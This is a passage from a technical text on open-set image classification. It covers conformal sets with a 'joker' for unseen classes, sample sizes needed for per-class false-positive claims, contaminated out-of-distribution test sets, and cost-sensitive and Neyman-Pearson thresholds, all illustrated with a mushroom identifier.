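Ordinary conformal prediction fails in this setting because its prediction sets contain only known labels. Xie and colleagues prove that marginal coverage can't exceed the probability that the next label is already known, whatever the target coverage. They illustrate this with a standard model in which, after *n* specimens, the next one belongs to a new class with probability *c*/(*c* + *n*), where the constant *c* controls how often new classes appear. If *c* and *n* are both 100, that probability is 0.5, so coverage is at most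 0.5 even though the target is 0.9.

Their remedy adds a "joker" to the set, a symbol for any class not yet seen. To decide when the identifier can leave it out, they use an idea that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that also carries Alan Turing's name. Good and Turing estimated the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species as *M*₁/*n*, where *M*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The conformal version is almost the same:

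$$\psi_0 = \frac{M_1 + 1}{n+1}$$

If the next specimen is new, the enlarged collection contains *M*₁ + 1 species with a single specimen. Each of the *n* + 1 specimens was equally likely to arrive last, so the chance that the last one was such a singleton is exactly ψ₀. The probability that the next specimen is a new species and ψ₀ is at most *u* is therefore no more than *u*.

Suppose the club has 1,000 specimens and 60 species seen once. Then ψ₀ is 61/1,001, or 6.1%. If the limit is 5%, ψ₀ exceeds it, so the identifier has to put the joker in every set. A second version avoids this by using the photographs. It replaces *M*₁ with the number of singletons that resemble the frequently seen species at least as much as the new photograph does. If only 10 of the 60 singletons do, the p-value falls to 11/1,001, or 1.1%, and the identifier can leave the joker out.

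The full method divides the permitted error α into three parts: one for leaving out the right known name, one for wrongly leaving out the joker, and one for wrongly leaving out all the known names. Because the parts add up to α, the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, whether the class is old or new. Xie and colleagues choose the division by testing several on the data. Their proof doesn't account for this step, though coverage stayed at the required level in their experiments. On photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the method met its 80% coverage target with all collection sizes from 2,000 to 6,000 pictures. The ordinary method fell short with the smaller collections, where many test photographs showed people not yet in the data.

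This guarantee is again an average over everything that arrives, so it doesn't limit false rejections for each species. Nor does it directly limit the false-positive rate. If α_unseen is the part of the error reserved for wrongly leaving out the joker, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{new class and no joker}) \le \alpha_{\text{unseen}}$$

The left side counts these mistakes as a share of all specimens, while the false-positive rate counts them as a share of the unknown ones. To convert the first to the second, the developer divides by the share of specimens that belong to new species. If α_unseen is 2% and new species make up 20% of arrivals, the identifier leaves out the joker for at most 10% of the new species' specimens. If new species make up only 1% of arrivals, the guarantee would hold even if the identifier left out the joker for all of them.

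## How much test data a per-class claim needs

A developer who can't meet the conditions for a guarantee can still fix the thresholds, collect unknown inputs and count how many the classifier wrongly names. Suppose the mushroom identifier, with a stricter threshold, calls none of 300 unknown mushrooms a death cap. An identifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would still get this result 22% of the time, so the test doesn't justify reporting a rate of 0%, or even "under 0.1%".

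### When the count is zero

Let *a* be the true false-positive rate for one class. If the *n* unknown inputs are independent draws from the same source, the chance of no false positive among them is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-a_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact form for small medical trials. The bound is 1% for 300 mushrooms, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

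Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. For a classifier, the equivalent question is which unknown inputs the tester chose, which the formula doesn't take into account. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as age groups, with *n* as the number of patients in the subgroup.

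### Which inputs count towards *n*

Whether each class needs its own *n* depends on the definition of the rate. Under rate (a), the share of all unknown inputs that the classifier accepts as class *k*, every unknown input is a trial for every class. The same 3,000 photographs serve the chanterelle, the fly agaric and the death cap. Under rate (b), only the unknown inputs whose best class is *k* count, so a claim of 0.1% needs 3,000 of those:

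| Class | Share of unknown inputs with this best class | Unknown inputs needed, rate (a) | Unknown inputs needed, rate (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle | 60% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Fly agaric | 30% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Death cap | 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One class in a larger classifier | 1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |

A test with 3,000 unknown inputs would contain only about 30 for the class in the last row. If the classifier rejected all 30, the upper bound on rate (b) would still be 9.5%.

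The claim under (b) needs more test data because it is stricter. If a given class is the best match for 1% of unknown inputs and the classifier accepts 0.1% of those, it wrongly assigns that class to one unknown input in 100,000.

A developer can reduce the labelling work by running the identifier on a large pool of unlabelled photographs and asking an expert to check only those with death cap as the best class. These are a fair sample for rate (b), because the best class defines the group. Photographs that the developer picks by hand because they look like death caps would not be a fair sample, and would probably give a higher rate.

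### A hundred claims at once

Suppose a classifier with 100 classes assigns exactly 0.1% of unknown inputs to each class. In a test with 3,000 unknown inputs, each class gets three false positives on average and has a 5% chance of getting none. About five classes will therefore have no false positives by luck, and a developer who claims a rate below 0.1% for those five will be wrong about all of them. The class with the most false positives will probably have about eight, which makes its measured rate nearly three times its true rate.

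The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of claims. Each class may then pass by luck with a probability of only 0.05%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/100)}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 7{,}600$$

The requirement grows slowly with the number of classes, and a thousand classes need about 9,900 unknown inputs. But under rate (b), each class needs 7,600 unknown inputs of its own, so the test needs 760,000 in total if each class receives 1% of them.

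A developer can skip the correction by deciding in advance to make the claim only if none of the 100 classes has a false positive. Any class with a rate above 0.1% would produce at least one false positive in at least 95% of such tests. But the classifier would have to reject all 3,000 unknown inputs, and a classifier that strict would probably also reject many known ones.

### When there are a few false positives

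With *x* false positives among *n* unknown inputs, the upper bound is the rate at which a count of *x* or fewer has a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,a_{\max}^{\,i}\,(1-a_{\max})^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For *x* = 0 this is the earlier formula. A computer solves it for other counts:

| False positives under one name | 95% upper bound with 3,000 unknown inputs | Unknown inputs needed for an upper bound of 0.1% |
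|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 17,000 |

A two-sided interval also needs a lower bound, the rate at which a count of *x* or more is just as unlikely. With a probability of 2.5% at each end, three false positives in 3,000 give an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. A report that gives only "0.1%" leaves out this range, in which the highest value is 14 times the lowest.

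In the original mushroom test, the death cap's 30 false positives give an interval of 2.0% to 4.3% for rate (a), whose denominator is 1,000, and 21% to 40% for rate (b), whose denominator is 100. At the higher threshold used for the curves, the classifier labeled 12 unknown mushrooms "death cap" and 6 "fly agaric". This is weak evidence that the death cap is more prone to false positives, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four if both names had the same true rate.

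### Test images that show a known class

These calculations assume that every "unknown" input in the test really is unknown. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this for a dozen collections that researchers use to test classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They looked at 400 random images from each and counted those that showed a known class. The last column below is the false-positive rate that a tester would measure for an ideal classifier, one that accepts 95% of known objects and no unknown ones:

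| Test collection | Images that show a known class | Measured rate for the ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | 51% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | 40% |
| 360 other ImageNet categories | 26.9% | 26% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% |

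Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves. Places has a category "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet has a class "mushroom", so correctly labelling a fungus "mushroom" counts as a false positive. In other images, the known object appears by chance, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

Known objects in supposedly unfamiliar test images inflate the false-positive rates of good classifiers more than those of poor ones, because good classifiers recognise more of these objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of the Species dataset, one network's false-positive rate fell by 26 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33 with the Mahalanobis distance. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained a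 known object.

The GHOST results, which cover both parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, show how much this can matter. At a threshold that kept 95% of known images, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 58% on the easy part and 47% on NINCO. If the network accepted 95% of the easy-part images that contain known objects, those images account for 51 of the 58 percentage points, and the rate on the truly unknown images was about 16%. If it accepted only 80% of them, because many of the objects are small or in the background, the rate was about 33%. Under either assumption, the easy part's truly unknown images were easier to reject than NINCO's, although the published rates suggest the opposite.

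Contamination distorts per-class rates more than the average, because the contaminated images are concentrated in the classes of the objects they show. The fungi in Species would greatly inflate the false-positive rate for "mushroom" and leave most other classes unaffected. Even the cleanest collection in the table is too contaminated to support a claim of 0.1% as it stands.

If few images pass the threshold, it is easier to check only those for contamination. Contaminated images that the classifier rejected then stay in the denominator and make the rate look lower than it is, but if they make up 5% of the collection, a measured rate of 0.100% means a true rate of at most about 0.105%. The person who inspects the images shouldn't know which ones the classifier accepted, since they may be tempted to excuse a mistake by finding a known object in the background. Mixing in some rejected images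 would hide which ones were accepted.

#### Collections checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes, by inspecting every image themselves. They excluded anything that fits even one of an ImageNet class's names. ImageNet's orangutan class, for instance, lists both the common name and the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the common name, so they don't count it as unknown. A tester of the mushroom identifier faces a similar decision, because people use the name "chanterelle" for several related species.

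ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked collection, has 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are large enough for fairly strict claims under rate (a). If a classifier with ImageNet's thousand classes rejected every image, the upper bound for each class, corrected for a thousand claims, would be 0.17% with NINCO and 0.03% with ImageNet-OOD.

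Under rate (b), NINCO and ImageNet-OOD support only very weak per-class claims. The average class would be the highest-scoring class for only 6 images in NINCO and 32 in ImageNet-OOD. Even if none of those images were false positives, the upper bounds on the class's false-positive rate would be 39% and 9%, and the correction would raise them further.

### Counting kinds as well as images

The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and photographs of the same species aren't independent in the way that matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the false-positive rate separately for each unknown class in NINCO. With the best combination of network and score they tested, and a threshold that kept 95% of known images, these were some of the worst results:

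| Unknown class | False-positive rate | Known class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The resemblance doesn't fully explain why fur seals are mistaken for sea lions. A network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has a "fur seal" class, correctly labeled 92% of the fur seals and mistook only 6% for sea lions, so the photographs show the difference.

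One unknown class can therefore determine the false-positive rate for a known class. NINCO has 92 images per class on average. If it had 92 fur seals and the classifier called all the accepted ones sea lions, they alone would give "sea lion" a per-class rate of 1.5%. A test without fur seals might find no false sea lions, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 0.05%.

For a claim about species that aren't in the test, the number of species tested matters more than the number of photographs. Suppose a mushroom identifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 photographs of 30 unknown species. Even if the tester drew those species at random, up to 9.5% of other species could still cause mistakes. With NINCO's 64 classes the corresponding bound is 4.6%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't draw them at random. They point out that nobody can sample at random from all the concepts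 a classifier might meet.

They recommend publishing the result for every unknown class, so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them. They also provide 17 sets of 400 simple artificial images, and count a detector as failing a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. One network accepted every plain black, white and grey image when it used the Mahalanobis distance, but none when it used the maximum softmax probability. A covered lens or a broken camera would produce such images, so the test is worth running even for a detector that does well on photographs.

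### Protocols with similar and dissimilar unknown inputs

The three divisions of ImageNet that appear in Bisgin and colleagues' experiments come from Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*. To control how similar the known and unknown classes are, they chose them with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Every class has 50 test images:

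| | Easiest to reject | Middle | Hardest to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 116 dogs | 30 hunting dogs | 151 mixed |
| Unknown classes | 166 non-animals | 55 other four-legged animals | 164 mixed |
| Unknown test images | 8,300 | 2,750 | 8,200 |
| Unknown images that may pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| CCR at 1% FPR, plain softmax | 33% | 19% | not reached |
| CCR at 1% FPR, entropic open-set loss | 41% | 23% | 30% |

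("Not reached" means that too many unknown images had a softmax probability of exactly 1.)

The number of test images limits how low a false-positive rate these curves can reliably show. In the middle protocol, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on only two images, and the true overall rate at that threshold could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.26%. Two false positives are too few to give useful information about any of the 30 classes.

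Networks trained with "negative" classes, the examples of things to reject, rejected new images of those classes better than plain softmax did. On unknown classes, Palechor and colleagues found no clear benefit in the two harder protocols. In the protocol of medium difficulty, the entropic loss raised the correct classification rate from 19% to 23%, but adding an extra class for the negatives lowered it to 11%. These results support Koch and colleagues' warning about testing on the kinds of thing a network has learned to reject.

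Palechor and colleagues acknowledge that their curves average over the known classes, and they call for a version of the confusion matrix for open-set tests. For false positives, it would have a row for each unknown class and a column for each known class, so fur seals misclassified as sea lions would appear as a high count in the "sea lion" column.

### Thresholds tuned on the test

A good test result means little if the tester tuned the thresholds on the same test data. Palechor and colleagues criticise papers that report an F-score after optimising a separate threshold for each class on the test set. ReAct clips unusually large feature values, and Rabinowitz and colleagues say that the clipping point was chosen on the test set in the original publication. When they compared ReAct with GHOST, they chose it on training data instead.

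Separate thresholds for each class make this problem much worse. Suppose a tester has 3,000 unknown inputs and sets a single threshold just above their highest score. The measured false-positive rate is then zero by construction. A new unknown input from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 3,001. Its chance of scoring highest is 1/3,001, so the measured rate is too low by only about 0.03 percentage points.

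Suppose the tester does the same for each of 100 classes, and each is the best class for 30 of the unknown inputs. The measured rate is again zero, but a new unknown input only has to score higher than 30 others to pass, which has a probability of 1/31. The classifier will therefore assign a class to 3.2% of new unknown inputs, a hundred times as many as with one threshold. The rule of three, applied to this test, would give an upper bound of 0.1%.

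Other choices, such as when to stop training, can have the same effect as tuning a threshold. In the easiest protocol, Palechor and colleagues' plain softmax network correctly named 7.7% of known images at a 0.1% false-positive rate after 120 rounds of training, but 27.0% after 20 rounds. They picked the earlier stopping point using a measure designed for validation data, which contained known and negative classes but no unknown ones. If they had picked it by trying each round on the unknown test images, part of the improvement could have been luck.

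The remedy is to keep two collections of unknown inputs, one for making all the developer's choices and one for a single final test, as operational open-set accuracy requires. The two collections should have no species in common, since otherwise the developer tunes the thresholds on the same look-alikes that appear in the test.

### When the reference data change

A binomial interval describes one fixed classifier. If the developer rebuilt it with different photographs of the same species, some inputs would get a different answer. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much the scores change.

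They used a simple detector that scores an image mainly by its distance from the nearest class average. The averages come from a reference set of labelled images, with 400 per class for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each class they drew as many images as before from its reference images, with repetition, so that some images appeared twice and others dropped out. They recomputed the averages and scored the same test images again. After 200 such draws, the standard deviation of an image's scores is its "verdict instability" *T*. Apart from a small correction, it follows a simple formula:

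$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma_k(x)}{\sqrt{n_k}}$$

Here *n*ₖ is the number of reference images of the nearest class, and σₖ(*x*) is how much those images vary in the direction of the new one. To test the square-root dependence on *n*ₖ, Lee and Kang gave the same ImageNet classes different numbers of reference images. Cutting the number from 400 to 100 should double the instability, and the median increase was a factor of 1.96. Cutting it from 500 to 25 should multiply the instability by 4.5, and the median was 4.2.

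If the identifier had 8,000 reference photographs of chanterelles and 100 of death caps, with the same variation in both, a score for "death cap" would be about nine times as unstable as a score for "chanterelle". If the score is one *T* from the threshold, there is about a 16% chance that another reference set would reverse the verdict. At two *T*, the chance is about 2%.

Depending on the dataset, between 4.5% and 9.9% of the draws also changed a test image's nearest class. In DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images with very unequal class sizes, the figure was 7% for the largest class (4,693 reference images) and 26% for the smallest (80). For an unknown input, such a change moves a possible false positive from one class's count to another's, so the per-class rates of rare classes are less reproducible than the overall rate.

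Lee and Kang also checked whether ordinary rejection scores remove the unstable cases. They let a detector abstain on up to half of the images, starting with those that a given score marked as most doubtful, and compared the average instability of the rest with what random abstention would leave. The results are averages over ten repetitions:

| Score used to abstain | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
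|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |
| Spread of the distances to nearby reference images | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |

A plus sign means that abstaining left a less stable set of verdicts than abstaining at random would have. Images far from every class tend to lie in directions in which the classes vary little, so their scores barely move. Such images are clearly unfamiliar, and a detector should reject them anyway. The result is therefore not a reason to avoid the Mahalanobis distance as a rejection score, and the effects are small on the two natural-image datasets. However, a developer has to check separately whether a score is well clear of the training data and whether the verdict would survive new reference data.

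Lee and Kang's study is limited because they resampled only their own simple detector and compared the other scores with that detector's instability. They also treated the threshold as fixed, although a real threshold also depends on a finite sample. And a verdict can stay the same across resamples but be wrong every time, as with the fur seals. A developer could adapt the method to per-class claims by rebuilding the averages and thresholds from resampled data, repeating the test each time, and publishing how much each class's false-positive rate varies.

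### What a per-class report should state

A reader can judge a per-class claim only if the report contains the following:

1. The definition of the rate, with its denominator, as in "30 of 1,000 unknown mushrooms".
2. The threshold rule. This includes whether the classes share one threshold, which data the developer used to set it, and whether any choice involved the test inputs.
3. The source of the unknown inputs. The report should list the kinds, the number of images of each, and how closely they resemble the known classes. It should also say who checked them for known objects and whether any kind appeared in training.
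4. The counts for each class: how many unknown inputs had it as their best class, how many of those the classifier accepted, and how many of the class's own members it accepted under the right name. A class can have no false positives simply because the classifier almost never uses its name. These last counts need intervals too, because a classifier that accepts all 50 test images of a class could still have a false-rejection rate of up to 5.8%.
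5. An interval for each rate, and the number of classes for which the developer corrected it. If the unknown inputs come from only a few kinds, the report should say that the interval applies to new images of those kinds.
6. The worst classes by name, with the unknown inputs responsible. For the mushroom identifier, this would show which poisonous species it had called chanterelles, and how often.

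## Dividing an error budget among classes

Per-class counts show how many unknown inputs a system assigned to each known class, but not how many a developer should tolerate. The developer sets that limit in advance with an error budget. If the system may assign 9% of unknown inputs to known classes, the developer has to decide how much of that 9% to allow for each class, and a sensible division depends on how serious each mistake is.

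### What each kind of mistake costs

Let *h*ₖ be the average harm when an unknown input gets the name *k*, *h*ⱼₖ the harm when a member of class *j* gets the name *k*, and *g*ⱼ the cost of rejecting a member of class *j*. Write *r*ⱼₖ for the share of class *j* that the classifier accepts as class *k*, and ρⱼ for the share that it rejects. If rejecting an unknown input costs nothing, the expected harm per input is

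$$H = \pi_U \sum_k a_k h_k + \sum_j \pi_j \sum_{k \ne j} r_{jk} h_{jk} + \sum_j \pi_j \rho_j g_j$$

The first sum covers false positives, the second covers confusions between known classes, and the third covers false rejections.

Suppose an unknown mushroom does 100 units of harm on average if the identifier calls it a chanterelle, the only name under which a forager would eat it, and 1 unit if the identifier calls it a fly agaric or a death cap. In the original test of 1,000 unknown mushrooms, each name had 30 false positives, so the harm was

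$$30 \times 100 + 30 \times 1 + 30 \times 1 = 3{,}060$$

Cutting the chanterelle's false positives to 10 saves 2,000 units, while cutting the death cap's to 10 saves 20. Either cut lowers the overall false-positive rate from 9% to 7%.

The figure of 100 is an average over all the unknown species that get the name. One in five might be poisonous and do 500 units of harm, while the rest do none. A stricter threshold that rejects only harmless species would then lower the false-positive rate without preventing any poisoning, so the developer should also count the poisonous species separately.

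### Three ways to divide ninety false positives

The simplest division gives every class the same limit, here 30 false positives per 1,000 unknown mushrooms. Another makes each class's limit inversely proportional to the harm of one false positive, so that every class contributes equally to the total harm. With the same total of 90 false positives, the limits are 0.45 for chanterelles and 44.8 for each of the other classes. The total harm drops from 3,060 units to 134.

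Such a strict limit may cost too many real chanterelles. The original test also included 8,000 chanterelles, 900 fly agarics and 100 death caps. Suppose that each needless rejection costs 1 unit, and that the chanterelle's threshold offers these choices:

| Unknown mushrooms accepted as chanterelles | Chanterelles rejected | Harm from false names | Cost of rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
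| 30 | 400 | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 |
| 12 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 960 | 1,000 | 960 | 1,960 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.45 | 4,000 | 45 | 4,000 | 4,045 |

The cheapest choice is 10. A developer who minimises expected cost makes this comparison for every class and treats the total of 90 as a ceiling:

| | Equal limits | Inverse to harm | Least expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
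| False chanterelles | 30 | 0.45 | 10 |
| False fly agarics | 30 | 44.8 | 30 |
| False death caps | 30 | 44.8 | 30 |
| Harm from false names | 3,060 | 134 | 1,060 |
| Known specimens rejected | 450 | 4,040 | 1,010 |
| Total cost | 3,510 | 4,174 | 2,070 |

The last column leaves 20 of the 90 allowed false positives unused. Moving them to the other two names would save fewer than 20 real specimens from rejection, so it isn't worth the extra false positives.

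The ranking depends on the loss assigned to each rejection. If rejecting a chanterelle counts as only 0.1 units, the strictest threshold in the first table has the lowest total loss, at 445 units. The ranking also depends on how many chanterelles are in the wood. If there are 80 instead of 8,000, rejecting half of them adds only 40 units, at one unit each. Limits inversely proportional to harm are therefore reasonable when rejections add little to the total loss, but they are hard to verify. Showing that the chanterelle's false-positive rate is below 0.045% takes about 6,700 unknown mushrooms, with none classified as a chanterelle.

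### Chow's rule with unknown inputs

The same comparison of costs can decide each photograph separately. Chow's 1970 paper, which Mary-Huard and colleagues cite as a standard treatment of rejection, gives the reject option a fixed cost. Let a right name cost 0, a wrong name 1 and a rejection *d*. If *p*ₖ(*x*) is the probability that input *x* belongs to class *k*, naming the most likely class has an expected cost of 1 − max *p*ₖ(*x*). The classifier should therefore name it only if

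$$\max_k p_k(x) \ge 1 - d$$

With *d* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9.

Unequal harms and unknown inputs need two changes. Let *u*(*x*) be the probability that the input is unknown, so that *u*(*x*) and the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1. The expected costs of naming class *k* and of rejecting are then

$$L_k(x) = u(x)\,h_k + \sum_{j \ne k} p_j(x)\,h_{jk}, \qquad L_{\text{reject}}(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,g_j$$

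A classifier minimizes its average loss over all inputs by giving each input the answer with the lowest expected loss. Tian and Feng (2021) prove this in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* for a classifier without a reject option, and the same argument applies when "unknown" is one of the answers.

Suppose a photograph can only show a chanterelle or an unknown species, and let *u* be the probability that the species is unknown. Mistaking an unknown species for a chanterelle has a loss of 100 units, and rejecting a real chanterelle has a loss of 1. The identifier should therefore label the photograph "chanterelle" when 100*u* ≤ 1 − *u*, which means *u* is at most 1/101, or about 1%. For the death cap, where both losses are 1 unit, *u* can be as high as 50%.

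These probabilities depend partly on how common each species is. With *f*ₖ(*x*) as the density of class *k* and *e*(*x*) as the density of unknown inputs, as in the BCOPS model, the condition becomes

$$\frac{f_k(x)}{e(x)} \ge \frac{\pi_U}{\pi_k} \cdot \frac{h_k}{g_k}$$

In the test, the right side is 12.5 for the chanterelle, 1.1 for the fly agaric and 10 for the death cap. A false death cap does a hundredth of the harm of a false chanterelle, but real chanterelles are 80 times as common as real death caps, so the death cap's threshold is nearly as strict as the chanterelle's. In the wood with 80 chanterelles, the chanterelle's figure rises to 1,250.

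To apply the rule, a developer needs the share of inputs that are unknown (π_U), the harm of giving an unknown input each known class's name (*h*ₖ), and how common inputs like *x* are among the unknowns, *e*(*x*). Softmax supplies none of these. Its probabilities for the known classes already add up to 1, which amounts to setting *u*(*x*) to zero, so an unknown species that gets a softmax probability of 0.999 for a known class looks almost free of risk.

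A developer who can't estimate *e*(*x*) can choose thresholds by counting errors on a sample of unknown inputs, as in the tables above. The right side of the formula then gives the point to aim for on the class's own curve. Tightening the chanterelle's threshold is worthwhile as long as each percentage point removed from its false-positive rate lowers its rate of correct classifications by less than 12.5 points. Going from 12 false positives to 10 meets this condition, with a loss of 10 points for each point removed, but going from 10 to 3 does not, with a loss of nearly 19. The result depends on how well the sample represents the unknown inputs the classifier will receive, since no threshold can guarantee a low false-positive rate for every kind.

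### Missing a real death cap

With harms of 100, 1 and 1, the death cap gets a loose limit on false positives. This is because the danger is failing to recognise a real death cap, and that harm belongs to the other two sums in the formula.

Suppose a hospital uses the identifier to find out what a patient has eaten, and each rejected death cap counts as a loss of 50 units because it delays treatment. At the higher threshold in the earlier test, the death cap had 12 false positives instead of 30, but the identifier recognised only 60 of 100 real death caps instead of 95. The stricter threshold therefore reduces the loss from false positives by 18 units but increases the loss from rejections by 1,750. A limit on false positives for the death cap would push the developer towards the stricter threshold, so the hospital needs a limit on false rejections of death caps instead, for example 2%.

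A rejected death cap does little harm to a forager who never eats unidentified mushrooms, but one accepted as a chanterelle could kill. If each such error counts as 1,000 units of harm, two among the 100 death caps do as much harm as 20 unknown mushrooms accepted as chanterelles. Lowering the death cap's threshold wouldn't prevent these errors, because chanterelle is the best-matching class for those photographs. The developer has to raise the chanterelle's threshold or train a network that confuses the two species less often. So the forager's version needs separate limits on death caps and unknown species accepted as chanterelles.

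### Caps in place of costs

Few developers could defend setting the cost of an error at exactly 100 or 1,000 units, and a cap on the rate of the worst errors may be easier to justify. Simić (2020), in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, describes both approaches for two classes. Cost-sensitive classification minimises the total cost of all errors. Neyman-Pearson classification, which is based on the theory of hypothesis tests, minimises the rate of the less serious error while keeping the rate of the more serious one below a cap.

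Tian and Feng extend the second approach to any number of classes. Let *R*ₖ be the share of class *k*'s members that do not get the right name, *w*ₖ the weight of that error, and *A* the set of classes with a cap αₖ. The problem is to find the classifier φ that achieves

$$\min_\phi \sum_k w_k R_k(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(\phi) \le \alpha_k \ \text{ for every } k \in A$$

The developer might cap the death cap's error at 2% and minimise the average error of the other two species.

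The solution turns the caps back into costs. It adds a charge λₖ ≥ 0 for every capped class, which makes the quantity to minimise

$$G(\lambda) = \min_\phi \Big[ \sum_k w_k R_k(\phi) + \sum_{k \in A} \lambda_k \big(R_k(\phi) - \alpha_k\big) \Big]$$

For fixed charges, the best classifier multiplies each class's probability by a cost and names the class with the largest product:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k\, c_k\, p_k(x), \qquad c_k = \frac{w_k + \lambda_k}{\pi_k}$$

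Classes without a cap have λₖ = 0. For the other classes, the algorithm then searches for the values of λₖ that make *G* as large as possible. Under a condition called strong duality, which is hard to check in advance, the classifier with those values solves the original problem. A class whose error is below its cap also has λₖ = 0.

The classifier gave the blurred death cap from the first comparison of scores a probability of 0.55 for fly agaric and 0.45 for death cap. If the search ends with a weight of 1 for fly agaric and 10 for death cap, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.55 and 4.5, so the answer changes from "fly agaric" to "death cap".

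#### When no classifier meets every cap

Two species that look identical in photographs can't both have an error rate below 5%. The classifier gives identical photographs the same name, which is wrong for at least one of the species, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%.

The search can detect caps that no classifier can meet. If a classifier meets the caps, the added charges are never positive, so *G* can't exceed its weighted error, which is at most 1 if the weights add up to 1. If *G* is above 1, then, no classifier can meet the caps. For the two identical species, with equal charges of λ and no weight in the objective, *G* is λ × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05), or 0.9λ, if the classifier makes no other errors. A charge of 2 makes *G* 1.8, which is above the limit, so the developer has to relax a cap, find better features or collect other evidence.

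#### Simulations, beans and patients

Tian and Feng estimate *G* in two ways. One averages the model's estimated probabilities over the training data, and the other fits the model on half of the data and counts its errors on the other half. Their main simulation had three overlapping classes with five features each. The task was to minimise the error rate of the second class while capping the error rates of the first at 5% and the third at 1%. They used 1,000 to 9,000 training examples and repeated each setting 500 times. Ordinary classifiers did not meet the caps. With either estimate, the new method kept both error rates close to their caps but made more errors in the second class than the ordinary classifiers did.

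They also tested the method on 13,611 dry beans of seven varieties, with caps of 5%, 1% and 3% for three of them. Ordinary classifiers met only the 1% cap. Most versions of the new method came close to all three, but the random forest version missed the 5% cap when it reused the training data, probably because the forest had overfitted. Splitting the data avoids that problem but leaves fewer examples for each step.

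The weakest evidence comes from the most safety-relevant test, which used 302 patient records and capped missed cases of Alzheimer's disease at 2%. Several versions failed until Tian and Feng enlarged the training set fivefold with artificial records, and then all of them came close to the caps. But only 89 of the patients had Alzheimer's. Even if a classifier recognised all 89, the upper bound on its rate of missed cases would be 3.3%, so 89 patients are too few to confirm a cap of 2%.

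### Caps when some training labels are wrong

These experiments treat the labels as correct, but collections of amateur photographs usually contain some wrong labels. If 8 of 100 photographs labelled "death cap" show other species, a classifier that names everything correctly appears to miss 8% of death caps. To meet a 5% limit on these labels, it has to misidentify at least three of those eight mushrooms as death caps, and it will make the same mistake on similar mushrooms in use.

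Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, correct for wrong labels without knowing in advance how common they are. Their algorithm treats the true labels as missing data. It estimates the probability of each possible true label for every example, then uses these probabilities to update the class shares, the mislabelling rates and a logistic regression model. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, then passes the corrected class shares and probabilities to Tian and Feng's method.

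In one simulation they changed 6.7% of the labels and used 5,000 training examples. These are the average error rates:

| | First class (cap 10%) | Second class (cap 15%) | Third class (minimised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the wrong labels | 7.7% | 10.0% | 98.2% |
| Correcting for them | 10.1% | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Training on clean labels | 10.1% | 15.2% | 3.5% |

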